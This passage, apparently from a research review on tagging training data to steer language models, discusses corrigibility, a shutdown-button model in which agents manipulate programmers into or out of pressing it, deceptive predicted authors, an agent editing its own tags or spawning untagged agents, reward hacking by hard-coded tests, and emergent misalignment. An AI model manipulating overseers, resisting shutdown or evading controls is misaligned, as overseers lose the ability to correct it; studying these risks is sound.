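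Finer labels helped a little on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. When the researchers split the failures into two classes by quality and gave each its own wording, the share of exactly correct answers rose by about one point for both models. Success labels can also be misleading on StrategyQA, another of their tests, because every answer is yes or no and a run with a poor search can be labeled a success after a correct guess.

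*NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later version of this work, compared training on marked failures with reinforcement learning and DPO. The smaller model averaged 55.9% on mathematics with marked failures, 51.1% with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 49.6% with DPO. It averaged 54.9% with unmarked failures, so most of the advantage again came from using the failed runs rather than from marking them. The comparison also used little data and allowed little exploration, which puts reinforcement learning at a disadvantage.

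More recent work combines the two approaches. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that research on tool use has increasingly turned to reinforcement learning. One such method, GRPO, learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all succeed or all fail. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used tags to solve this problem. They first fine-tuned a model on successful and failed runs, with a high-reward or low-reward token before each of the agent's turns. During reinforcement learning, they gave different tokens to different attempts, so that the attempts at each task were more likely to include both successes and failures.

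They tested this on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which an agent has to use software tools over several turns:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO with tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Fine-tuning with tokens, then GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Tokens in both stages | 85.00% | 48.75% |

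The percentages imply a test set of only 80 tasks, so with tokens added to the second stage, Qwen solved nine more tasks and Llama two more. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, but that stage added failed runs as well as tokens, and no model in the comparison was trained on the same failures without tokens. Judging by the results of Wang and colleagues, the extra data may account for much of the gain. The best model also beat Claude Opus 4.5's score of 61.25%, but it had trained on tasks from the same benchmark.

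The low-reward token was useful here because it produced failures for GRPO to learn from. In deployment, the developer always supplies the high-reward token.

Other researchers use failed runs without conditioning the agent on failure. *AgentHER* (2026) replaces the goal of a failed run with one that the run did achieve. Two language models must agree that the run achieves the new goal, and the agent's observations must support every factual claim in that goal. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a separate model learns to predict the results of an agent's action. One version predicts only whether the run will succeed or fail, in a single line. This is closer to the warning token of Maini and colleagues than to a tag that the user requests.

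### From success to conduct

All of these labels record whether an agent completed its task, and an agent can complete a task by bad means. Zhong and colleagues count a run as successful if it makes every required tool call and leaves files and databases in the correct final state. An agent that also read a private file would pass, as long as it left the file unchanged. Similarly, if an agent deletes a database when asked to update one record, rewriting the goal could turn the run into a valid example of how to delete a database.

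A tag for conduct would need a separate label, such as whether the agent stayed within its permissions or reported its errors. A preference model could supply this label, and Anthropic has used preference-model scores to select agent transcripts, although such scores can reflect the overseers' preference for pleasant reports. Return conditioning can handle more than one target. *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* (2023) adapts the Decision Transformer to generate trajectories with a requested behaviour, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to request several returns at once. A developer could therefore ask for a completed task with no breaches of permission, but the model would need enough recorded runs that achieved both. There would be few such runs if agents in the data usually finished difficult tasks by exceeding their permissions.

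## Can a tag express corrigibility?

A tag for staying within permissions covers what an agent does while people leave it alone, but corrigibility concerns what it does when they try to stop or change it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say that an agent should accept correction, preferably assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not manipulate its overseers. It should also repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too.

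These are mostly claims about what an agent would do if something happened, whereas a labeller sees only what did happen.

### One shutdown, several motives

Suppose a log shows that an operator pressed a stop button and the agent stopped. The agent may have been willing to accept correction, had no preference either way, or calculated that resisting would bring closer supervision. A simple model by Soares and colleagues shows that the stop itself reveals little about which explanation is right.

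In their model, the agent takes a first action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a final action. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives the ordinary value of its task. If somebody does, it receives c_high for shutting down and a lower amount for anything else, so it always shuts down. The expected value of a first action a is therefore

P(no press | a) · v(a) + P(press | a) · c_high

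where v(a) is the value of the task after that action. Take an invented case in which the task is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. For a cost of 1, the agent can manipulate them so that they press it only 10% of the time, or so that they press it 90% of the time.

| Value of shutting down (c_high) | Leave the programmers alone | Discourage a press | Provoke a press | What the agent does |
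|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Discourages a press |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves them alone |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provokes a press |

All three agents stop when the programmers press the button, so a labeller that checked only for this would pass every run. In most runs of the first agent, the programmers never attempt a correction because the agent has already talked them out of it, so these runs look like uneventful successes. The labeller could detect this only if the log included the agent's first action and the labeller recognised it as manipulation.

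The second agent behaves well here because it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent may need this indifference to avoid steering its programmers, but indifference covers only part of their definition of corrigibility. An indifferent agent would leave a broken button unrepaired, because repairing it takes effort and gains the agent nothing.

Tests of corrigibility can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating the motive. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 questions about how an AI would act, including some on avoiding shutdown and preserving its goals. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the model's own values while appearing aligned to evaluators. The second option is explicitly deceptive, but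 a real development log might show only a technical choice and a satisfied evaluator. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that single questions with two options are simplistic and measure what a model tends to choose rather than what it can carry out.

### Where would the examples come from?

People have written a great deal about obedience, but little of it resembles the behaviour that Soares and colleagues describe:

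| Corrigible behaviour | A similar human case | Where the similarity ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting shutdown | An employee accepts dismissal | The employee can find another job |
| Accepting a change of goals | A patient agrees to psychiatric treatment | The patient usually wants the change |
| Reporting its own faults | An engineer reports a design error | The fault is in the product, not in the engineer's aims |
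| Building only correctable successors | A manager trains a replacement | The employer controls the replacement anyway |

Obedience can be a misleading sign of corrigibility. A courtier who carries out every order may have manipulated the king, through flattery, into giving the orders the courtier wanted. An employee who objects openly to a decision but then hands over the keys is closer to being corrigible. A labeller that looked for obedience might pass the courtier and fail the employee.

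Text about AI is fairly common. Tice and colleagues' keyword filter for AI and hostile non-human minds flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. But text that mentions AI doesn't necessarily show a capable system accepting correction, and few such systems existed when people wrote most of the text on the web. Developers can have language models write the missing examples, as Tice and colleagues did without tags. The writer of an invented example can also state the AI's motive, so the labeller doesn't have to guess it, but then the document already contains most of the information that a tag would add.

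### Marking text about misbehaving AI

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AI having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. One remedy he proposes is conditional training, in which developers would mark text about misbehaving AI with a special token during pretraining and later generate text without that token. As with other tags, the model would still learn from the marked text.

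This labeller's task would be easier than scoring corrigibility, because it would only have to recognise a subject. For example, the subject is obvious in a story about a computer that kills its crew to avoid being switched off. The token should then make such AIs less likely to appear in ordinary output.

But unmarked text would still contain people trying to stay alive. Turner's post refers to an analysis of which training passages most influenced a model's response, and one of those passages was about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data* cited the next most influential passage as evidence that the model understood self-preservation even without fiction about AI.

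Turner described an experiment he wanted someone to run, first at small scale and then at an industrial laboratory. Tice and colleagues tested the broader claim by adding and removing text about AI, but they didn't mark the examples of misbehavior with a token. None of the tagging experiments in the previous sections targeted corrigibility.

Turner also raised the related idea of giving the AI a new name, a token with no history, and using it only in favourable text. In a forum post also called *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice's team reports a preliminary test of this idea. They introduced such a token during midtraining, a late stage of training on selected text, through stories that mentioned it only in positive contexts. When told that it was the character with this name, the model chose misaligned actions somewhat less often than a model trained on ordinary data. The effect was weaker than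 that of the team's synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.

One of the researchers suggested that the stories were too diffuse, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave as the synthetic documents had. A commenter suspected instead that the synthetic documents did better because they were written about the same scenarios as the test questions. The token names a character rather than recording a score, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference tags.

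Some readers of Turner's post doubted that a separate token would be safe. One worried that the model would learn the good character together with its opposite, so that a successful attack would bring out all the bad behaviours at once. When Turner asked for evidence, the reader cited work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples also misbehaves in many other situations. That work shows that bad behaviours can appear together, but not that a separate token makes this more likely.

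Another reader expected a superhuman AI to rediscover deception as it became more competent, whatever it had read. Turner replied that he was concerned that repeated statements that AIs deceive might make a model more inclined to deceive. He didn't expect to keep models ignorant of deception. The reader largely accepted this for near-term models but thought deception by those models mattered much less than deception by later ones.

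### Would a predictor resist shutdown?

Korbak and colleagues argue that training with tags may have another advantage. Conditional training produces a model that predicts text, which may avoid some of the risks of using reinforcement learning to train agents. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* applies similar reasoning to the shutdown problem. An ideal predictor's objective covers only its next prediction, so it has no incentive to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. It has no incentive to shut down either, but the essay leaves shutdown to the larger system that runs the predictor.

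This would also avoid a problem that Soares and colleagues found with penalties. An agent that benefits from deceiving its programmers still has a reason to do so even if they penalise deception, and it may look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. A preference tag gives an ideal predictor no reason to look for such methods, although the labeller may still approve manipulation that they don't recognise.

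Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues agree in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that predictors may be less prone to deception than other systems. Prediction is a simpler goal to learn than satisfying human preferences, and pretraining doesn't directly reward long-term plans. A model also needs less understanding of its own situation to predict text. But they expect such understanding to become useful eventually, and a model that predicts people must learn something about how people plan. Later training could lead the model to use what it learned about planning for its own goals.

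The more immediate difficulty is that a predictor can predict what an agent would do. A model with no stake in whether the shutdown button is pressed can still write the words of a character who has one, and, if the model controls software, that character's commands. So whether the system resists shutdown depends partly on whose behaviour the model is predicting.

### When the likeliest author is a misaligned AI

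Hubinger and colleagues warn that a demanding condition can change the likely author of a text. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 probably came from human players, but one from 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a model prompted for a complete solution to AI alignment, dated one year from now, might predict that the most likely author is a deceptive superintelligence. It would then imitate what such a system would publish to manipulate its readers. This imitation could be dangerous even if the model itself were far from superintelligent.

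Bayes' rule shows when this becomes likely. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a malign superintelligence having written a text, and a probability of one to such a system meeting any condition. If human authors meet the condition one time in 20, as with the strict toxicity tag, the probability of a malign author rises only to about one in 50,000. If they meet it one time in ten million, the probability rises to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the warning matters little for ordinary tags, which ask for common kinds of text.

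The disagreement with Korbak and colleagues is therefore narrower than it appears. Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. They doubt that it can safely produce much more capable work, because beyond some level no human could plausibly have written the output.

A corrigibility tag runs into trouble sooner, because people don't have shutdown buttons, so a model that shows corrigibility has to write as an AI. Hubinger and colleagues mostly recommend predicting humans, to lower the risk of a malign author. They consider conditions that make powerful AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, and training only on older data or on text with AI writing removed.

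Their closest remedy is to condition on a world in which developers build AI by safer methods. They would use this mainly as a backstop, because someone must first know which methods are safe. They also suggest attaching real dates and web addresses to training text, which would help a model tell a research report from a parody. But they stress that these labels are still observations, which someone could fake or get wrong. A corrigibility tag would likewise record only that a passage looked corrigible to the labeller. If a corrigible AI and one pretending to be corrigible produce the same passages, the tag makes both more likely by the same factor.

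Longer records could help distinguish a sincere AI from a pretender. A story in which an AI spends several decades passing up many safe opportunities to seize power fits a sincere AI better than it fits most pretenders. But it fits a patient enough pretender almost as well, so this kind of evidence accumulates slowly.

Developers are also unlikely to stop at conditional training. Korbak and colleagues expect it to reduce the reinforcement learning that a useful assistant needs, not replace it. The safety argument then depends on whether the model remains a predictor after that training. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain, because reinforcement learning might reuse the model's knowledge of planning to produce an agent that pursues reward. To reduce this risk, they suggest mixing in more pretraining or penalising drift from the original model.

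### Who controls the tag?

A user can change what the model writes by changing the tag, whether or not the model is disposed to accept correction. A chatbot's operator can change the tag between replies or stop the program. As long as the model can only produce text for the operator to read, its disposition to accept correction may matter little.

Castillo and colleagues protected their labels from text in the prompt by passing them through a separate encoder, but an agent with access to files and other programs might be able to bypass that protection. If it had permission to edit its own settings, it could change the labels before they reached the encoder. It could also start a second agent without the tag. The user would then keep control only if the agent left that control intact, as Soares and colleagues require of a corrigible agent. A corrigibility tag would have to produce that restraint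 even though the agent could change the tag itself.

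## What do several tags, or labels in words, add?

A single "bad" tag doesn't record why a passage failed. A villain's lie in a novel, a fraudster's email and a rude but truthful product review might all get the same tag, and a developer who blocked that tag would lose all three kinds of writing. More detailed labels can distinguish them. Researchers have tried several kinds, mostly while fine-tuning finished models, and others have only been proposed.

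### A tag for each behaviour

The simplest extension is to give each behaviour its own tag, as Dearnaley proposed in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. He suggests tags for deceit, power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy, and for emotions such as anger. Other tags would mark the context of a whole document, such as fiction, research, opinion or a high-stakes setting, because an invented detail that is creative in a novel would be a hallucination in medical advice.

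An opening and a closing tag would surround each passage that shows the behaviour. When the model generates text, the developer could lower the probability of an opening tag or set it to zero, and could change these settings partway through a response. For example, the developer could prevent a customer service bot from ever opening a passage tagged as angry, whatever the customer wrote, but allow such passages in a tool for novelists.

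Since the model learns to predict these tags, developers could also use the tags' probabilities to detect attacks. Suppose the deceit tag normally has a probability of 0.001, but this rises to 0.3 after a user pastes in a long prompt. The developer's software would still block the tag, but it could record the jump and alert someone to a possible attack. This would work only for the kinds of deceit that the labeller had caught in the training text.

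A commenter on the proposal objected that a model that can't produce the bad tag couldn't explain why something was bad or warn anyone about it. But Dearnaley would leave warnings about deceit untagged, so the model could still report that someone else had lied. Another commenter worried that a bug or a leak of the model's parameters would let someone request the worst behaviour directly. Dearnaley agreed that publishing a model with a criminality tag would be unwise.

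He lists other limits himself. Someone has to divide bad behaviour into a manageable number of categories and build a labeller for each. Classifiers are hard to protect against carefully chosen inputs, so skilled attackers would probably still succeed. Yes-or-no tags also draw sharp lines through matters of degree, so he suggests adding levels of intensity, such as "somewhat" angry. Every change to the tags requires another round of pretraining, so he recommends trying them out in fine-tuning first. Nobody had tested the scheme when he wrote, and he called it a research avenue rather than a finished solution.

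The 844 features that Castillo and colleagues used partly address the problem of choosing categories in advance. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. They cut the 65,536 components to 16,261 by discarding those that were too rare, too common or too unclear, then grouped and selected from the rest. If a concept has no feature of its own, a developer can combine existing features.

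They also trained a program to choose the combination of features from a one-sentence description. They compared its choices with combinations calculated from example texts, using a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The trained program scored 0.41 on new concepts, while matching the description to the features' own descriptions scored 0.03. A large vocabulary therefore reduces the need to plan ahead, but it can miss much of what a developer means.

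### Labels for source and character

Some useful labels, such as a page's web address, come with the text and don't need a judge to assign them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes training a model with web addresses, then removing them for the final part of pretraining so that the model also learns to work without them. The researchers did not study whether the addresses keep their effect after chat training.

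The same sentence deserves different trust in different places, and a source label helps with this where scores do badly. It might also teach a model about reliability without anyone grading the sources. In the fine-tuning experiment with random six-character strings, a model learned more from definitions marked with the string that had proved reliable. A web address could work the same way if facts from that site often agreed with the rest of the corpus. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used artificial definitions and two strings, while the web has millions of sites of mixed quality.

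A persona token names a character instead of a source. Tice's team introduced one through positive stories. The Hyperstition project, which produces fiction about AI systems that behave well, calls its version *special persona training*.

A persona token can stand for a whole pattern of conduct, including how a character balances honesty against kindness, and nobody has to score each passage. But the model has to infer the pattern from the stories, and the developer can't adjust one trait without the others. If the character in the stories is always both obedient and honest, the token gives no guidance when an order requires a lie.

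### Scores for several aims

Numerical labels allow finer control and have been tested more. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that reinforcement learning usually relies on a single score and fixes values that users can't change later. They instead fine-tuned a model on responses labelled with separate attributes, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and let the user request a level of each.

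In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) gathered better ratings for this purpose. About 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings, along with four attributes from an older dataset, Open Assistant, and used it to label the Open Assistant conversations. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on the labelled conversations. To generate answers, they requested 4 for most attributes and 0 for toxicity, humour and creativity.

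On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the model scored 7.54. The same model trained on the same conversations without labels scored 6.29, so the labels made a large difference. Reinforcement learning on another public dataset gave 7.21. (On a different benchmark, NVIDIA reported that a SteerLM model beat two other chat models, but these had different sizes and foundations, so the result says little about the labels.)

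The researchers also removed one label at a time. The table shows the effect on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and on the reading level and length of the answers:

| Label removed | TruthfulQA | Reading level (US school grade) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
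| Complexity | 0.537 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that each label controls its own attribute, because removing it worsens the matching measure. Their results support this well for complexity and verbosity, where removing the label affected the matching measure more than removing any other label did. The conclusion is doubtful for correctness, because removing that label lowered the TruthfulQA score less than removing coherence, complexity or verbosity did. The gain in truthfulness therefore can't be credited to the correctness label in particular. Some of the differences are also small enough that they may be due to chance.

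The paper's direct tests of control covered only complexity and verbosity. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity moved the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1. The paper reported no similar test that varied correctness alone, the attribute closest to the harder targets.

Part of the difficulty is that nothing in the original method checks whether a response has the ratings that the prompt requested. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a correction, SteerLM 2.0, which aims for the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

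P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and a is the set of requested ratings. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, and a rating model estimates how likely each is to have the requested ratings. Further training then moves the fine-tuned model's probabilities towards the right-hand side. After this training, responses match the requested ratings more closely, as judged by the rating model.

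When aims conflict, the developer also has to decide which scores to request. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that contained scores from separate models for aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They requested the maximum score for any aim with at least an equal share of the user's weight, and lowered only the others. If a user gave helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, they would request the maximum helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 40% of the way up its scale. This worked better than setting the scores in proportion to the weights, at 80% and 20%, which means requesting less of every aim than the model might achieve.

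This method gave better trade-offs than reinforcement learning on a weighted sum, as scored by the same models that had supplied the labels. It took 153 hours of GPU time, compared with 1,477 hours for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning total covers five models, one for each weighting, at about 295 hours each. A developer who needed only one fixed weighting would therefore save about half the GPU time.

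Some requests are impossible to satisfy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no length. A model asked for this combination may respond unpredictably. They replaced target scores with a direction, which states how much each attribute should count. An invented example with two answers shows how this works:

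| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Value with direction (1, 0) | Value with direction (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Brief | 60 | 40 | 60 | 24 |

The value is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. With the direction (1, 0), only helpfulness counts, and the full answer has the highest value. With (0.8, −0.6), length counts against an answer, and the brief one has the highest value. Every direction has a best available answer, so the user can't ask for an answer that doesn't exist.

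They gave the model each prompt with five directions, generated 16 responses for each direction and kept the one with the highest value. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. By their own reward model's scores, the trained model beat both SteerLM and DPO. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. The researchers suggest that the two judges have different preferences. If so, some of the advantage in the first comparison came from fitting the reward model's preferences.

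Separate scores help with conflicts between aims because the developer can choose the trade-off when using the model rather than when labelling the data. Guo and colleagues' tokens for honesty and helpfulness served the same purpose. But the benefit depends on which scores remain separate. Wang, Lin and colleagues' helpfulness score averaged four ratings, including honesty and truthfulness. A user could therefore trade helpfulness for brevity, but could not ask for more honesty at the expense of the other three qualities.

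### Rare combinations

As developers add attributes, fewer segments get the top grade on all of them. Suppose developers grade every segment on ten independent attributes, and a tenth of segments get the top grade on any one of them. The share with the top grade on all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The corpus that Castillo and colleagues repeated to train their larger model had 54 billion distinct tokens, or roughly 210 million segments of 256 tokens. The expected number with all ten top grades would be 0.02, so a request for all ten would almost certainly be for a combination that never appeared in training.

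This is close to a worst case. The share changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Request | Share of segments that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Top tenth on ten independent attributes | 1 in 10 billion |
| Top half on ten independent attributes | 1 in 1,024 |
| Top tenth on three independent attributes, with the rest left open | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top tenth on ten related attributes | About 1 in 1,000 |

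The last row assumes that once a segment has one top grade, its chance of getting each further one is 60% instead of 10%, which gives 0.1 × 0.6⁹. Real attributes are often correlated like this. In *HelpSteer*, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. But if two attributes always match, the second adds no information. A separate honesty score is most useful for text that is honest but unhelpful, or helpful but dishonest, and a strong correlation makes such text rare.

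Conflicting attributes have the opposite effect. Yang and colleagues plotted reward scores for a public dataset of chat responses and found that few responses were near the top on two rewards at once, so they had the partly trained model write more. They requested the maximum on every reward but one, scored the results, discarded responses that fell below a threshold on every reward, and trained on the rest. This improved the trade-offs, although training on the original data alone already gave good ones. But training on the model's own responses loses an advantage of tagging a fixed corpus, because it can reinforce falsehoods that the scorer misses, as happened with GRPO and the lie detector.

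A model may also be able to combine tags that it has never seen together. For two labels a and b that each depend only on the text x, the ideal model gives

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x) · p(b | x)

A model could learn the factor for each label from the many segments that have only that label. A model trained on plenty of brief text and plenty of accurate text might then write something both brief and accurate. But nothing in training forces a network to learn the labels as separate factors. Developers could test whether it does by leaving one combination out of the training data and requesting it afterwards.

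Dearnaley relies on this kind of generalisation when he proposes tags for benevolence and selflessness. He points out that individual sentences showing such conduct are common, since people at work usually act in their employer's interest. But people almost never keep acting that way for complete strangers when their own lives are at risk. He expects that a capable model could extend the pattern without much difficulty, though he had no experiment to support this prediction.

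### Labels in words

A written label can describe a combination of behaviors that no one anticipated when designing the scores. If an agent repairs a program but doesn't mention that it also changed the payment settings, it might get 3 out of 5, the same score as a slow repair with an honest report. A written label could identify the unreported change. It could also give context, such as that a false statement is a quotation in an article about a cover-up.

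*Chain of Hindsight* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) fine-tunes a model on sequences of several answers to the same prompt, each introduced by a simple phrase labeling it good or bad. The model can therefore learn from the contrast between the answers. To generate text, the developer supplies the positive phrase. In tests on summaries and dialogue, human raters preferred the results to those of competing methods.

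*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) uses longer comments. In its dialogue experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote feedback on responses, and a model learned to produce responses that fit the feedback. The model's *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is, was similar to that of DPO. The researchers' version of SteerLM had a very high perplexity, which can be a sign of unnatural text.

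That is weak evidence that words work better than numbers, because the researchers' version of SteerLM differed from the original in how it obtained both ratings and responses. In *HelpSteer*, by contrast, the model with numerical labels had a much lower perplexity than the same model without them (2.9 against 8.2). The NVIDIA toxicity experiments compared words and numbers more cleanly, and a sentence worked slightly better than a two-valued numerical label. The sentence conveyed no more information than the number, so its small advantage may have come from words that the model had also seen in ordinary text.

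A drawback of detailed comments is that each describes a particular response, so the exact label a developer wants at generation time may never have appeared in training. A request for an agent that "completed the repair and reported every setting it changed" works only if the model has learned how a comment's meaning relates to behaviour. This is an extreme case of the rare-combination problem, although familiar words give the model more to generalise from than a new set of numbers would.

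Other text in a prompt can also weaken the labels in it. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Pythia, to follow either a written instruction or a SteerLM-style list of their features with levels. When an automated attacker added text to the prompt, the written instruction kept 85% of its effect and the list kept 73%, compared with 92% for labels in the separate encoder. Richer wording did not protect the label against a stronger attack that adjusted the model's numerical inputs directly. Both prompt-based labels kept only 33–42% of their effect, while the encoder kept at least 81%. The encoder's advantage may come partly from training, because its model had also seen the labels throughout pretraining.

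Written labels can also describe bad conduct to limit its influence on the model. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour in the examples, then removes the instruction after training.

### Errors that the labels share

Several labels can amount to a single check if they share the same mistakes. Suppose a developer labels 10,000 persuasive but false passages for accuracy, honesty and use of evidence, and 20% wrongly pass on each label. If the mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of the passages, or 80, will pass on all three. If one judge assigns all three labels and a confident style leads it to pass the same passages each time, 2,000 will pass on all three.

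Most of the methods above are vulnerable to this problem. One model predicted all nine attributes for *HelpSteer*, and GPT-4 wrote every rating in UltraFeedback, the dataset that Wang, Lin and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Human ratings carry the same risk, because one person may give an impressive answer high marks for everything. The correlation of 0.85 between correctness and helpfulness may reflect both this habit and a real connection between the two.

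Wang, Lin and colleagues warn that their method could exaggerate a reward model's biases, and that a model could produce harmful content if the reward model fails to recognise it. Changing the direction wouldn't help, since every direction uses the same scores. A written explanation from the same judge wouldn't help either, and might make a mistaken verdict look better supported.

Labels that draw on different evidence are less likely to be wrong about the same passage. A web address comes from outside the text, a comparison with a source document can expose an unsupported claim, and an agent's log can show that a test failed. A developer could combine these with a judge's score and look closely at passages where they disagree. But all these signals would still miss a lie that agrees with its sources and leaves no record of what the writer believed.

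## Does a tag remove a behaviour or only make it conditional?

Conditional training includes the bad segments, so a model that writes civilly under the good tag has also been trained extensively to produce abusive text. More detailed labels spread this training over more tags without reducing it.

The model should behave worse under the bad tag when less of the corpus carries that tag. Either tag multiplies the probability of each segment it covers by one over the tag's share of the corpus. In the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, about 95% of sentences had the bad tag, so it should make an insult only about 1.05 times as probable as in ordinary text. If a labeller gave the bad tag only to the 2% of sentences that were deceptive, the tag would make each of them 50 times as probable. A more accurate labeller for deception would therefore also make the model more deceptive under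 the bad tag.

When readers asked about this, Korbak said the models tended to write toxic text under the bad tag, though not always, because the threshold was so strict. His team had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two tags. One suggestion was to delete the bad token from the vocabulary and the parameters before releasing a model, so that anyone who wanted the bad behaviour would have to rediscover the numbers that represented the token. The model would still retain everything else it had learned from the bad text.

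Leftover behaviour matters more for deception than for toxicity, because people are more likely to notice an insult than a lie. Suppose a model lapses in 1,000 out of a million conversations, and users recognise 95% of insults but only 10% of lies. Users would miss 50 of the lapses if they were insults and 900 if they were lies. A developer who relied on complaints would underestimate the rate of lying by a factor of ten.

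### Requesting the bad trait during training

The most direct evidence on behaviour that depends on a label comes from inoculation prompting, in which prompts request a bad trait during training but not afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers, all in capitals, to school mathematics problems. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

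The effect depended on the prompt at test time. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, 35% of answers were in capitalised English under a standard helpful-assistant prompt, and 75% were when the prompt also asked for concise answers.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. When a model trains on a token with probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to about a tenth of its size.

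This explanation requires the model to know what the instruction means. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German. They then trained it on German answers with a prompt saying that it was Alice, and it kept speaking Spanish as a second character, Bob. Without the first stage, training with the same prompt made the model speak German as Bob too. An arbitrary label can therefore work like an instruction once a model has learned what it stands for, and training with preference tags gives the model millions of chances to learn this.

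The more serious tests looked at emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. Adding a single instruction during training that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this effect in models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks, or odd artistic tastes. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it without the instruction, so inoculation had suppressed the broader misbehaviour but not the narrow habit.

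In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other faults. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. Two of their four inoculation instructions still left the model better at writing correct programs than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing doesn't by itself explain the result.

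Instructions that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculation. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating and for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But wording also mattered. Telling the model to "respond" as if the user were correct was much less effective than telling it to "behave" that way.

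These experiments gave mixed results on whether the model keeps the behaviour. Inoculation made two of six models more compliant with requests for bad behaviour. But in the experiment on toxic replies, the inoculated model was less abusive than the ordinary one even when someone asked it to be mean. Wichers and colleagues didn't need to label each example as good or bad, but they had to know in advance which fault to describe.

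### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the training data. They studied three ways to counter emergent misalignment: mixing bad examples with ordinary ones, training on ordinary examples afterwards, and giving the bad examples an acceptable context, which includes inoculation prompting. They did not study preference tags, and they fine-tuned finished models in every experiment.

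The researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had other models judge the answers. They then added cues from the training data, such as a code-like format or a classroom setting:

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
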